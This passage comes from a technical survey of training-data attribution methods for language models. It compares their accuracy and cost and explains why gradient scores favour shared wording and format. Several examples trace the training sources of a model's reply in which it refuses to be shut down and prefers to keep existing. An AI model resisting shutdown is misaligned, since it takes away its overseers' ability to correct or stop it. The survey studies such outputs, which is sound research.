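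SOURCE can handle training that stopped early and training in stages. When a model is pretrained on one dataset and fine-tuned on another, influence functions assume that the final parameters are optimal for both, even though fine-tuning may have erased part of what the model learned in pretraining. SOURCE gives each stage its own segments, so a researcher can estimate what would have changed if a text had been missing only from pretraining.

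The segments are a weak point because gradients and curvature change during training. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) adds that SOURCE also assumes the two are independent within a segment. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examined the errors of methods that follow the training run, but not MAGIC's. The largest error came from a mismatch between the calculation and the training set-up, and a version designed for AdamW corrected it. The remaining error depended on the learning rate and the length of the run.

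### Differentiating through the whole run

MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom introduced in 2025, does not approximate the path of training. Each example's score is still the derivative of the query's loss with respect to that example's weight, which is normally 1. To compute it, MAGIC works backwards:

1. Train the model and save some of its states along the way.
2. Compute the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final parameters.
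3. Go back one training step. Work out how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the loss through this step, then convert the gradient into one for the state before the step.
4. Repeat until the start of training, and add up each example's contributions.

To predict the effect of removing a group of examples, MAGIC adds up their derivatives and reverses the sign. Saving the state after every training step would take too much space, so the algorithm keeps a few states and recomputes the others when needed. One query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. On CIFAR-10, a query took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But the computation for TRAK and EK-FAC barely increases with more queries, whereas MAGIC needs a new backward pass for each.

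The backward pass retraces one particular sequence of states, so the recomputed states must match the original ones. That requires the same initial parameters, the same order of data and deterministic calculations. With everything but the data fixed, each choice of data produces exactly one model. For Ilyas and Engstrom, the scores should therefore predict how this specific model would have turned out with different data.

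Training must also be *smooth*, meaning that doubling a small change in a weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training set-ups don't meet this requirement. One workaround is to start from a model that has already trained for a few hundred steps, but then MAGIC cannot score the data from those steps.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for TRAK and EK-FAC. For the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma-2B, it reached 0.97 on fine-tuning data, and the older methods did no better than chance. These tests favour MAGIC because they hold the seed fixed, while TRAK and EK-FAC estimate average effects over many runs. They also remove little data, and a derivative is most accurate for small changes. When Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) replicated MAGIC in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*,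 its LDS on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.91 with 1% removed to 0.78 with 5% removed. For a small language model fine-tuned on simple stories, it was at least 0.995 in both cases.

Chen and colleagues also reduced the computation needed for large sets of queries. One backward pass can differentiate a weighted sum of many queries' losses, and a limited number of these sums is enough to estimate each query's scores. With 100 passes for 500 queries, their method, SPELL, had an LDS of 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on the stories. Both values are far below MAGIC's with a separate pass for every query, but better than those from using the 100 passes on 100 of the queries and guessing the other queries' scores from the results.

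In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on a model with 86 million parameters, trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic for 30,518 steps. The gradient that MAGIC passes backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step. Growth of 0.5% a step multiplies the gradient by about 10⁶⁶ over the run, far more than 32-bit arithmetic can represent, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Clipping the gradient kept the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds. With 12 subsets each, neither figure is distinguishable from chance.

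The method worked well over short stretches. In a model with 152 million parameters, the median LDS was at least 0.86 in each of four stretches of 100 steps. But when runs differed in seed, batch size or optimiser, their rankings of the same blocks of text had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09, so a ranking that is accurate for one run can be useless for predicting the next. That is acceptable for explaining an existing model, but a developer deciding which texts to drop before retraining would have to average over many runs.

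Lee and colleagues found more consistent results for whole kinds of data. Worked arithmetic examples, which shared the format of the test questions, were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks, and this pattern recurred across runs. When the researchers left out all worked examples during a longer stretch of training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. Adding up the scores would probably not have predicted this, because the worked examples' average score was close to zero. However, the four kinds of arithmetic data ranked in the same order in the extreme scores as in the deletion test.

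### Learning scores from subsets

*Datamodels* (Ilyas and colleagues, 2022) computes scores by regression, without gradients. As with the LDS, one trains models on many random subsets and measures the behaviour of each model. One then fits a regression that predicts the measurement from which examples are in the subset, and each example's coefficient is its score. In the earlier invented example, texts A and B together gave 0.9 and texts B and C gave 0.4, so swapping A for C lowered the result by 0.5. With D in place of B, the same swap lowered it by 0.6. The best additive fit averages these two differences, so it scores A 0.55 higher than C.

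Datamodels do not need convexity, convergence or an accurate derivative, but they still assume that the effects of individual training examples add together. They also require many training runs. Chang and colleagues consider this impractical for pretraining language models, where even one run is expensive.

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, try to obtain similar measurements from a single trained model:

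1. Assign each training text to several of K overlapping subsets.
2. For each subset, fit a small *steering operator* that uses the model's activations (its internal signals) to shift its predictions. The model itself stays frozen. The fitting procedure favours operators that improve predictions on the subset's own texts and leave other predictions alone.
3. Apply every operator to the query and record how much the loss changes.
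4. Look for a small number of training texts that would explain all K measurements if effects add up.

The last step is like pooled blood testing, in which a laboratory finds a few infected people using far fewer tests than there are people. In their largest experiment, Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 subsets for about 11.4 million texts. They calculated that this is enough if about 50 texts account for a prediction. If thousands of texts each contributed a little, the method would pick out some of them and give most of the others a score of zero.

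The fitting procedure uses no retrained models, although Dagli and colleagues describe the operators as fitted to the effects of retraining. An operator learns to make the texts in its subset more likely, and the method assumes that training on those texts would have a similar effect on the query. In pretraining tests on models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, STRIDE had an LDS of 0.16 to 0.18, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 for LoGra, an influence-function method that uses projected gradients. For the largest model, STRIDE took about 10 hours and LoGra an estimated 52.

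In one published example, a model continued a sentence about humans trying to shut it down by saying it would refuse. STRIDE's highest-ranked training text was advice to federal contractors on preparing for a government shutdown. The shared word is obvious, but without a retraining test we can't tell whether the text contributed to the model's response.

### Scores without training gradients

The simplest scores don't account for the effects of training. TF-IDF and BM25 measure how many words two texts share and give rare words more weight. Embedding methods use a separate model to turn each text into a vector and then compare the vectors. Hidden-state similarity compares activations from the model under study instead. All of these methods take little compute and rely on the assumption that texts resembling the output contributed to it.

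*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states, text embeddings and TF-IDF, which measures word overlap, with gradient methods. The tests used a language model with half a billion parameters, fine-tuned on four instruction datasets. The average LDS was 0.04 for hidden states, 0.08 for text embeddings and 0.10 for TF-IDF. Among the gradient methods, it was 0.11 for TracIn, 0.16 for LESS and 0.18 for LoGra. But most of TF-IDF's average came from one dataset, a collection of safe and unsafe answers, on which it scored 0.25, close to LoGra's 0.27. On the other three, TF-IDF never exceeded 0.08.

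Sun and colleagues then trained AirRep, a text encoder for attribution. They fine-tuned the language model on 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each and measured the loss on other texts. They used these results to train AirRep to predict which of two subsets would help more with a given text. When AirRep scores a group, it gives more weight to the examples with the strongest individual scores, positive or negative, so the group's score is not simply the sum of its members' scores.

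AirRep averaged 0.26 on the four datasets, the highest LDS in that comparison, with vectors of only 384 numbers. Once trained, it processes texts about 80 times faster than the gradient methods. Dagli and colleagues later reported STRIDE results on the same datasets that average 0.25. In their pretraining tests, STRIDE scored slightly higher than AirRep.

Once trained, AirRep scores examples using only their text, so its scores cannot reflect what a particular model learned from them. Dagli and colleagues planted copies of maths problems in a model's training data. AirRep found the copy for 90% of the problems the model had memorised and 94% of those it had not. AirRep is good at finding copies, but finding a copy does not show whether it had any effect on the model.

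*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) presents DABGO, a method that measures how training on the output would affect the loss on the training texts. Starting from the finished model, DABGO takes ten gradient steps that make the output more likely and, separately, ten that make it less likely. A training text's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two altered models. Measuring influence in this reverse direction is reasonable because the influence formula gives the same value when z and q are swapped. Apart from a one-off estimate of curvature, DABGO needs no gradients for training texts, but each query requires evaluating the whole training set twice. Because the score is an absolute value, texts that made the output less likely can rank as high as those that made it more likely.

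To test DABGO, Berdoz and colleagues took one training step on the top-ranked texts and measured how much the output's probability changed, in either direction. For a model trained on Wikipedia, DABGO's top ten texts changed the probability by 78% on average, compared with 57% for BM25's and 9% for TrackStar's, the same as for random texts. TrackStar ran without the part of R that comes from the queries, which may have put it at a disadvantage. In a retraining test, removing DABGO's texts raised the loss more than removing the other methods' texts, but this covered only four outputs.

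### Accuracy and cost

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that includes MAGIC, SOURCE, TrackStar, TRAK and EK-FAC. The paper compares four of these methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, using 50 queries and 400 retrained models. The LDS was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. The paper recommends using the method closest to full unrolling that the available compute allows, but MAGIC and SOURCE need intermediate states from training. If a developer has published only the final model, outsiders can use these two methods on their own fine-tuning but not on the original pretraining.

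Quirke and colleagues also used MAGIC on a model with 7 billion parameters by training only LoRA weights. They scored individual tokens by their effect on the model's performance on biosecurity questions. Retraining without the 10% of tokens that had helped most raised the loss on these questions by 0.062, whereas leaving out a random 10% raised it by 0.003.

LDS figures from different experiments are not comparable because they depend on the model, the dataset, the share of data removed and whether the seed is fixed. For example, the EK-FAC score on GPT-2 in the Bergson test is well below the one that Vary and colleagues obtained by averaging over ten models. In the table, only rows with the same test are comparable. "Four datasets" means the average over the four instruction datasets that Sun and colleagues used.

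| Method | Information used | Main cost | Best reported LDS | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Gradients at several checkpoints | One gradient per example and checkpoint | 0.11 | Four datasets |
| LESS | Adam-adjusted gradients of LoRA weights | As for TracIn, with smaller gradients | 0.16 | Four datasets |
| TRAK | Projected gradients from several models | Training the models, then one gradient per example and model | Below 0.4 | Fixed-seed tests in *MAGIC* |
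| TrackStar | Projected and rescaled gradients from the final model | One gradient per example, reusable | 0.18 | GPT-2 on WikiText |
| SOURCE | Gradients and curvature at about six checkpoints | An EK-FAC calculation at each checkpoint | 0.39 | GPT-2 on WikiText |
| MAGIC | Every step of one repeatable run | Three to five training runs per query | 0.996 | Small model fine-tuned on stories |
| Datamodels | Outputs of models trained on subsets | Very many training runs | Depends on the number of runs | – |
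| STRIDE | Activations and fitted steering operators | Fitting up to 1,000 operators | 0.25 | Four datasets |
| AirRep | Text, plus results of earlier fine-tuning | 10,000 short fine-tuning runs, done once | 0.26 | Four datasets |
| Hidden states | Activations of the model | One evaluation per text | 0.04 | Four datasets |
| TF-IDF | Words | Almost none | 0.10 | Four datasets |
| DABGO | Change in loss on each training text | Two evaluations of the training set per query | None reported | – |

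## Why gradient scores favour surface features

A gradient can have billions of entries, which makes it hard to see why a training text's gradient is similar to the query's. But for a single layer and a single token, the comparison splits into two simpler ones, which explain much of why gradient scores favour texts that look like the query.

### One layer and one token

A linear layer multiplies its input activations a by a weight matrix W, which gives the outputs s = Wa. The *error signal* δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to these outputs. Each weight connects one input to one output, and its gradient is the input times the error signal at that output. The gradient for all the weights together is

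∇L = δaᵀ

This is an *outer product*, a table of every entry of δ multiplied by every entry of a. The dot product of two such tables, one for a query token q and one for a training token z, is

(δ_q · δ_z) × (a_q · a_z)

The score for two tokens is therefore the similarity of their error signals times the similarity of their activations. It is high if the model was in a similar internal state at both tokens and needed a similar correction.

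Grosse and colleagues found that a training text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. In a text with the opposite order, the model predicts the completion-like phrase before it has read the prompt-like one. Its activations at that point therefore don't match those for the query, which may explain the weaker influence.

The error signal is simplest in the output layer, which turns the final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives this signal as the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the actual next token. Suppose the next token is "existing" in both the query and a training text, and the model gave it a probability of 0.1 each time. Both error signals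 then have −0.9 in the entry for "existing", and that entry alone adds 0.81 to their similarity.

Suppose the training text has "living" instead, again with a probability of 0.1, and in each text the model gave the other word 0.05. The entries for these two words contribute −0.045 each. The other entries add very little if the model spreads the remaining probability over many tokens. A near-synonym can therefore have a slightly negative error similarity, because making "living" more likely takes probability away from "existing".

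Lower layers receive the output error after backpropagation has multiplied it by the output layer's weights. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar weights there, so "existing" and "living" can produce similar error signals. Ran and colleagues compared scores based on the output-layer errors with scores based on the multiplied errors, using Pythia-410M, a small open language model. They ranked seven candidate texts against the query "The cat is sleeping on the blanket". With the output-layer errors, a text about cat food and blanket orders ranked fifth, just ahead of "Feline dozing on coverlet". With the multiplied errors, the "Feline" text rose to fourth and the cat food text fell to sixth. Even with the output-layer errors, two other paraphrases ranked second and third, though they shared only the word "on" with the query, because the scores also depend on activations.

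### Adding up over tokens

The gradient of a text is the sum of the gradients of its tokens, so a comparison of two texts involves every token of one and every token of the other:

score = Σ_t Σ_u (δ_t · δ_u)(a_t · a_u)

Here t runs over the tokens of the query and u over those of the training text. If the query has 50 tokens and the training text has 500, the sum has 25,000 terms. A feature that occurs in both texts contributes a term for each pair of occurrences. If the query has 10 bullet points and the training text has 20, they form 200 pairs, while an idea that each text expresses in one word forms only one.

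The number of pairs matters less for tokens that are easy to predict, because their error signals are small. If the model gives each bullet marker a probability of 0.5, the matching entries contribute 0.25 per pair and 50 in total, before multiplying by the similarity of the activations. At a probability of 0.99, they contribute 0.0001 per pair and 0.02 in total, far less than the 0.81 from one shared word that the model did not expect. (In the lower layers, the error signal at a token also includes its effect on later predictions, so a predictable token can still count there.)

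How strongly shared words affect the scores also depends on the model. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training texts that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would prefer to continue existing. For their model with 810 million parameters, all of the 20 most influential texts shared short strings of tokens with the query but otherwise had little or nothing to do with it. One concerned Anglican bishops in the American colonies, and another was about a coalition government with "no right to continue existing". For the model with 52 billion parameters, the top text was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and it shared few words with the query. The formula was the same for both models, so the larger model probably represents the texts more abstractly.

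Shared formatting can have a similar effect without any shared words. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, took questions from five benchmarks and wrote each in seven answer formats, including True/False, Yes/No, A–D, 1–4 and JSON. They measured the noise-corrected cosine between the answers' gradients in eight models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. The cosine was about 0.4 for answers to different benchmarks in the same type of format, but close to zero for answers to the same questions in different types of format.

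Kim and colleagues left out the tables that convert tokens to and from vectors, to keep shared vocabulary from producing the result. Shared vocabulary could still contribute, because the error signal from a shared answer such as "B" also reaches the rest of the network. However, formats with entirely different answer words, such as A–D and 1–4, also aligned with each other. A model choosing between four options is probably in a similar state whether the question is about arithmetic or science.

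The alignment is not necessarily an estimation error. Training on multiple-choice questions may well lower the loss on other multiple-choice questions, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that data in the right format often does improve benchmark scores. They object to treating a high gradient score as a sign that two examples require the same skill. In the fine-tuning data that LESS selected for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, they also found that letter answers were 3.7 times as common as in the pool, though they still made up only about 3% of the selection, up from 0.9%.

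### Style and content as two directions

Suppose gradients had only two directions, one for style and one for content. The query is an encyclopaedia-style sentence that states a fact, and its gradient is (3, 1). Text A is an encyclopaedia sentence about a different fact, and Text B is a forum comment that states the same fact in slang.

| Text | Gradient (style, content) | Dot product with the query | Cosine with the query |
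|---|---|---|---|
| A: same style, different fact | (3, 0) | 9 | 0.95 |
| B: same fact, different style | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.32 |

Text A ranks first on both measures, although it is unrelated to the fact. The cosine adjusts only for the gradients' lengths, and most of the query's gradient points in the style direction.

The dot products correctly predict the effect of one small training step. At the same learning rate, a step on A would lower the loss on the query 4.5 times as much as a step on B. But the dot products could be badly wrong as estimates of the effect of leaving A out. If thousands of other texts have the same style, the model would have learned it without A, and a plain dot product does not account for those texts. A correction for curvature can reduce this estimation error.

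If the style is rare, though, the model may really have learned it from A. Even a perfect estimate would then correctly rank A first, because the loss on the query includes the loss on its style. That ranking would be right for the query as a whole, but a researcher interested in the fact would have wanted a ranking for the fact alone.

### Large gradients

For a given query, ranking by dot product is the same as ranking by the length of each training gradient times its cosine with the query. A text with a long gradient can therefore score highly despite a low cosine. For example, with a third direction added in which the query's gradient is zero, a garbled text C might have the gradient (4, 0, 50). Its dot product with the query is 12, more than A's 9, but its cosine is only 0.08.

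Examples that the model predicts badly often have large gradients. At the output layer, the error for the correct token is −0.1 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and −0.99 if the probability was 0.01. Garbled, mislabelled and unusual examples tend to have high losses, and the same few can rank near the top for many unrelated queries.

In an image classification example, Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, compared the ten training images that influence functions ranked highest for one test picture with the ten that had the highest gradient cosine. Influence functions often returned images that appeared to be outliers or to have high losses, whereas the cosine returned images that looked like the test picture. Bacha and George prefer the cosine, partly because people find its results easier to understand. But this comparison involved no retraining,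 so it does not show which images contributed more.

A high rank for an outlier can also be correct. If no other examples push the model in the same direction, leaving out the outlier may change the model more than leaving out a typical example. But the rank is too high if the training procedure limited the outlier's effect. Developers often cap the size of each update, and optimisers such as Adam rescale it, but a dot product of raw gradients accounts for neither.

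A text's length can also affect the magnitude of its gradient. LESS compares gradients by cosine similarity to keep this from affecting its influence scores, but Kim and colleagues cite work by Qirun Dai and colleagues (2025) in which the size of the scores still correlated with completion length.

Sometimes a visible feature shared by the top-ranked training images is the actual cause of a mistake. Bacha and George added a red square to the corner of training pictures of sheep and trained a classifier to tell sheep from cows. The classifier often mistook sheep without the square for cows. The gradient cosine ranked sheep with the square as the most influential training images for these mistakes, and a map of the pixels that most affected the score highlighted the square. The test picture had no square, so an ordinary explanation of that picture highlighted the sheep.

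To see how this depended on the training data, Bacha and George ran a second experiment. They trained a small classifier 17 times on images of dogs, ships and cars, varying the share of dogs with a coloured patch from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, the classifier mistook more ships with the patch for dogs, and the pixel maps concentrated more on the patch.

### A loss over every token

Suppose the query is the loss on a whole answer of 155 tokens, of which 5 state a fact and the other 150 could have come from any encyclopaedia article. Each of the 150 adds 0.02 to the gradient in the style direction, and each of the 5 adds 0.2 in the content direction. The totals are 3 for style and 1 for content, as in the two-direction example, even though each content token contributes ten times as much as each style token. Averaging the loss over the tokens would divide both totals by 155 and leave the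 ranking unchanged.

The tokens that contribute most to the gradient can also be ones that matter little to a researcher. Suppose a model gives harmful advice so reliably that each word has a probability of 0.99. The error signals for those words are tiny, so they contribute little to the gradient. A choice between "but" and "however", each with a probability of one half, contributes far more. The problem is likely to be worst for behaviours that a model has learned thoroughly, because these involve the least uncertainty.

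A more accurate estimate would not help, because the score correctly describes what affects the loss on the whole answer. Researchers can instead restrict the loss to the tokens of interest, as TrackStar does by leaving out the question's tokens. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that this is not always enough. Many of their answers were a single letter or word, yet the gradients still aligned by format rather than by subject.

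### Which layers to compare

Gradients for every layer take a lot of memory, so many implementations compare only a few layers. This makes the estimate less accurate, since the other layers also contribute to a training example's effect. It can also make surface features count for more or less, depending on which layers are compared. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread fairly evenly across the layers of their models on average. But influence in the lowest and highest layers came from texts closer to the query in wording, while influence in the middle layers came from texts related to it more abstractly.

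A plain dot product over all layers gives more weight to layers with larger gradients. Ran and colleagues found that, in a model with 32 billion parameters, the squared length of the gradient was 27.8 times as large in the output layer as in an average transformer layer. They take this as a reason to use the output layer alone, which saves a great deal of computation. However, the output layer is also where the error signal depends most directly on the exact words.

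Yeh, Taly and colleagues, in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022), argue against using only the last layer for a different reason, which they call the *cancellation effect*. Their simplest example involves a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output for every input. Some training examples push the bias up and others push it down by the same total amount, so it never moves and plays no part in what the model learns. Yet almost every example has a gradient for the bias, and this gradient contributes to almost every score. To measure the effect for a set of parameters W, they compute

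C(W) = total length of the gradients of all examples, times the learning rate / total distance that W moved

Both totals cover the saved checkpoints. A high C means that the examples' gradients were large but mostly cancelled out. In a small classifier of news articles, C was 16,789 for the 102 biases and 2,555 for the other parameters outside the word embeddings, of which there were about 21,120.

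Yeh and colleagues then deleted the training examples that TracIn ranked as most helpful for a test article, retrained, and measured the change in the model's score for the correct topic. With the biases included in the calculation, the average change was −0.036. Without them it was −0.065, so the 102 biases had made the ranking considerably worse. They repeated the test with one layer at a time, always without biases:

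| Layer | Average cosine between two examples | Cancellation ratio | Change after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 |
| Second | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 |
| Third | 0.21 | 3,126 | +0.012 |
| Last | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 |

In the later layers, even unrelated examples tended to have similar gradients, which makes it harder to tell which matters for a particular query. Much of this difficulty comes from estimation error. If one of the examples pushing a bias up were removed, the bias would soon settle close to its old value, but TracIn scores the push as if nothing opposed it.

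As a remedy, Yeh and colleagues propose using only the word embeddings, the vectors that represent each word at the model's input. A word's embedding receives a gradient only from texts that contain the word, so the score becomes a sum over the words two texts share. The gradient also depends on the word's context, so the score can reflect more than this surface overlap. For the word "not", the similarity was 0.34 between two sentences that used it to negate something, and −0.05 when one of them said "not only". One text can also have some influence on another when they share no other words, because every text contains the same start and end tokens.

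In a classifier of toxic comments, deleting the examples that the embedding method ranked highest lowered the score for the correct class by 0.100 on average, compared with 0.013 for the last-layer method. When Yeh and colleagues used TF-IDF instead of activation similarity in the last-layer method, the score fell by 0.067, so shared words evidently helped to identify real causes in this classifier. Among the 5,000 comments with the least word overlap, deletions had no effect with any method unless the researchers had kept the embeddings fixed during training. But on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the TF-IDF version lowered the score by only 0.004, while a version of the embedding method lowered it by 0.198. Counting shared words is of little use in that task because a single "not" can reverse the answer.

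Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute that the amount of cancellation shows which layers to use. They added wrong labels to eight language-understanding datasets, computed influence scores from different groups of layers, removed the 30% of examples with the lowest scores, and retrained. In the three models for which they report cancellation, its correlation with accuracy after retraining was between −0.3 and 0.3 for every group of layers. The embeddings had the least cancellation on average in all three, but in the larger models early and middle attention layers usually gave better results. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, no choice of layers did better than removing examples at random.

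These results don't show which layers are best for tracing a particular output. Vitel and Chhabra tested how well the scores find mislabelled examples that lower accuracy in general, and layers that are good for this may not be good for finding the sources of one answer. Yeh and colleagues limit their conclusion about the last layer to classifiers trained as a whole and say it may not hold for models that generate text. The rankings also depend on how one combines the scores. Vitel and Chhabra usually averaged them over many test examples, and this way TracIn on the final layer of Mistral 7B ranked 12th among the combinations of method and layer. When each test example instead voted for the training examples to remove, it ranked joint first.

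### Filtering by shared words

Surface features can also affect the result before anyone computes a training gradient. In some searches, Grosse and colleagues saved computation by using a TF-IDF filter, which let through only texts that shared words with the query. In the two-direction example, text B states the fact in slang and may share few words with the query. If the filter removed B, it would get no score, however good the attribution method was.

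The filter does not make the scores of the remaining texts less accurate, but those scores show only which of the texts that share words with the query contributed most. A reader could mistake the list for a ranking of the whole training set. Treating the shared words in such a list as evidence about how the model learned would be circular, since the filter guarantees them.

Long texts share some words with almost any query, so this kind of filter does not exclude every abstract match. The filtered text that most influenced the 52-billion-parameter model's reply about being shut down was an imaginary argument between the body parts and moods of someone with a chronic illness. Grosse and colleagues link it to the query through the theme of carrying on in the face of an ending. The texts about bishops and coalition governments are not labelled as filtered data, so the filter probably does not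 explain the words they share with the query. A researcher could check how much a filter has missed by computing gradients for a random sample of the discarded texts and seeing whether any score higher than those on the list.

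## What experiments show about surface matches and real causes

Researchers check attribution lists in two main ways. In a search test, they mark training texts in advance, such as those that state a given fact, and see how high a method ranks them. In a training test, they either run a retraining test or train the model for a further step on the top-ranked texts. Different methods often do best on the two kinds of test. Word matching is good at finding texts that state a fact, but the texts that gradient methods rank highest tend to have more effect on the model.

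### Shared words in early experiments

Much of the early work was on classifiers. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), Xiaochuang Han, Byron Wallace and Yulia Tsvetkov studied, among other things, models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models can learn the shortcut of answering yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words. Han and colleagues built a measure from influence scores that helps reveal artifacts of this kind in the training data. Word overlap probably did cause the models' answers here, so finding it throughout the list of influential training examples was informative. The overlap was also between the two sentences of a single example, so the result does not show that attribution favours training texts that repeat the query's words.

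In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) compared attribution methods with BM25 on real facts. They fine-tuned mT5-base, a multilingual language model, on Wikipedia sentences with one name blanked out, and kept the facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. They counted every sentence that states a fact as a source of that fact. For each fact, they took the reciprocal of the rank of the first such sentence, which is 1 if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second. The average over all facts is the *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR).

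They also made a second benchmark to reduce the advantage of shared words. It has 50,000 invented facts about 5,000 invented entities. Each entity has four names, so that "4-entity" can also appear as "entity-IV", and the wording of the relations varies too. No model could have known these facts beforehand or inferred them from others. These are the MRR scores:

| Method | Real facts | Invented facts |
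|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| TracIn, fine-tuning checkpoints | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| TracIn, pretraining checkpoints | 0.62 | – |
| Hidden states, fine-tuned model | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Any text with the same answer | 0.15 | 0.36 |

BM25's lead on real facts does not prove that TracIn's estimates were wrong. mT5's pretraining data already included Wikipedia, so fine-tuning may only have strengthened facts the model had partly learned. If so, the sentences that Akyürek and colleagues counted as sources contributed little, and a correct method could rank them low. The model must have learned the invented facts from the fine-tuning texts, and TracIn did identify those texts.

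Part of TracIn's weakness looks like an estimation problem. Once a model has learned a fact, its loss on that fact is close to zero, and so is the gradient. Scores from late checkpoints therefore contain little signal, a problem Akyürek and colleagues call saturation. Saturation would explain why TracIn did better with checkpoints saved before the model had learned the facts.

The comparison was also easier for the gradient methods than for BM25. To save computation, the researchers ranked only a few hundred candidates for each fact: the true sources, BM25's top 100, 100 random texts with the same answer and 100 other random texts. Ranking the whole training set would leave BM25's score unchanged, but the other scores could only fall. BM25 would therefore still win on real facts, but it might not lose on invented ones. A small candidate set can greatly inflate a score. When Chang and colleagues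 tested TRAK on real facts, its MRR was 0.401 with 300 wrong candidates per query and 0.001 with the full set of 19.6 million sentences.

*FASTTRACK* (2024) gives examples of how each kind of method fails. For a claim that a company's network reaches more than 100 million visitors a month, BM25's second-ranked text gave the figure as 95 million, which contradicts the claim even though the text shares most of its words. BM25's precision and recall also fell sharply when the researchers paraphrased the texts. TracIn missed texts that contained the right fact in a differently constructed question, probably because blanking out the same word produces similar gradients whatever the fact.

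### Larger models and more abstract matches

Grosse and colleagues found that as models grow, the most influential training texts share less wording with the query, as with the reply about being shut down. When they translated queries into other languages, English training texts had more influence on the translations in larger models than in smaller ones. A method that only matched tokens could not produce this pattern.

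In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues searched 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining data for the documents that influenced models' answers to factual questions and reasoning problems. Each factual question had mostly its own set of influential documents, and these often contained the answer. Reasoning problems of the same type tended to share influential documents, which rarely contained the answers. Many of these documents showed how to carry out a procedure, for example with formulas or code.

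Both results concern influence scores, which neither team checked by retraining its large models. Chang and colleagues point out that such studies covered fewer than 100 model outputs each and searched only a small part of the pretraining data. Given what Kim and colleagues found about gradients, shared format could also explain why one document influences many problems of the same type. Deleting the procedural documents while keeping others in the same format would be a much stronger test of the conclusion about reasoning.

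### The tail-patch test

Chang and colleagues ran a search test and a training test on the same 5,415 facts. They wrote each fact as a sentence for the model to complete, such as one asking which country Carleton College is in. The query was always the correct answer, even if the model would have answered differently. For the search test, they looked for sentences stating each fact among 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia. On average, only 2.5 sentences stated a given fact.

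The training test, which they call *tail-patching*, has four steps:

1. Take the finished model and record the probability it gives to the correct answer.
2. Take one training step on a single top-ranked text, with the same settings as in pretraining.
3. Record how much the probability of the answer has changed.
4. Return to the finished model, repeat this for each of the ten top-ranked texts, and average over texts and facts.

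BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding texts that state the fact, but TrackStar's top texts raised the probability of the answer more. Many of them strengthened the model's general expectations, such as which answers usually go with a relation, which entities are common, or which names belong to which places. For instance, an article about other American colleges might make "USA" a more likely answer for Carleton College without mentioning Carleton. The article would have a real influence on the model, even though it would be a wrong result in a search for the fact. Such influence is also consistent with Sindlinger and colleagues' deletion experiment, in which models kept most of their factual accuracy without the sentences that state the facts.

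Tail-patching takes far less compute than repeating the pretraining of an 8-billion-parameter model, but it tests the effect of adding a text at the end of training, which is different from leaving it out at the start. If a model learned a fact early on from an encyclopaedia article and can now predict that article almost perfectly, the article's gradient is tiny. Another training step on it would change almost nothing, even though the model might never have learned the fact without it. The test is also close to what gradient methods already calculate, which favours TrackStar over BM25. The results are good evidence about which texts would make the finished model more likely to give an answer, but much weaker evidence about which texts it originally learned the answer from.

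TRAK did even worse, because on average its top-ranked Wikipedia sentences made the correct answer less likely. When a single training step on a text has the opposite of the predicted effect, that is a sign of a bad estimate. Chang and colleagues say this happened because TRAK used the gradient of a different output function, applied a correction to whole examples instead of individual tokens, and did not scale the gradients to the same length.

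The search test and the training test agreed more for larger models and after more training. Both this result and the one from Grosse and colleagues fit the idea that better models organise texts more by meaning. A text can state a fact in different words from a question about it, and the fact is the most relevant thing the two could have in common. The results may look opposed because texts that state a fact often do share words with a question about it.

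### Changing the answers to break word overlap

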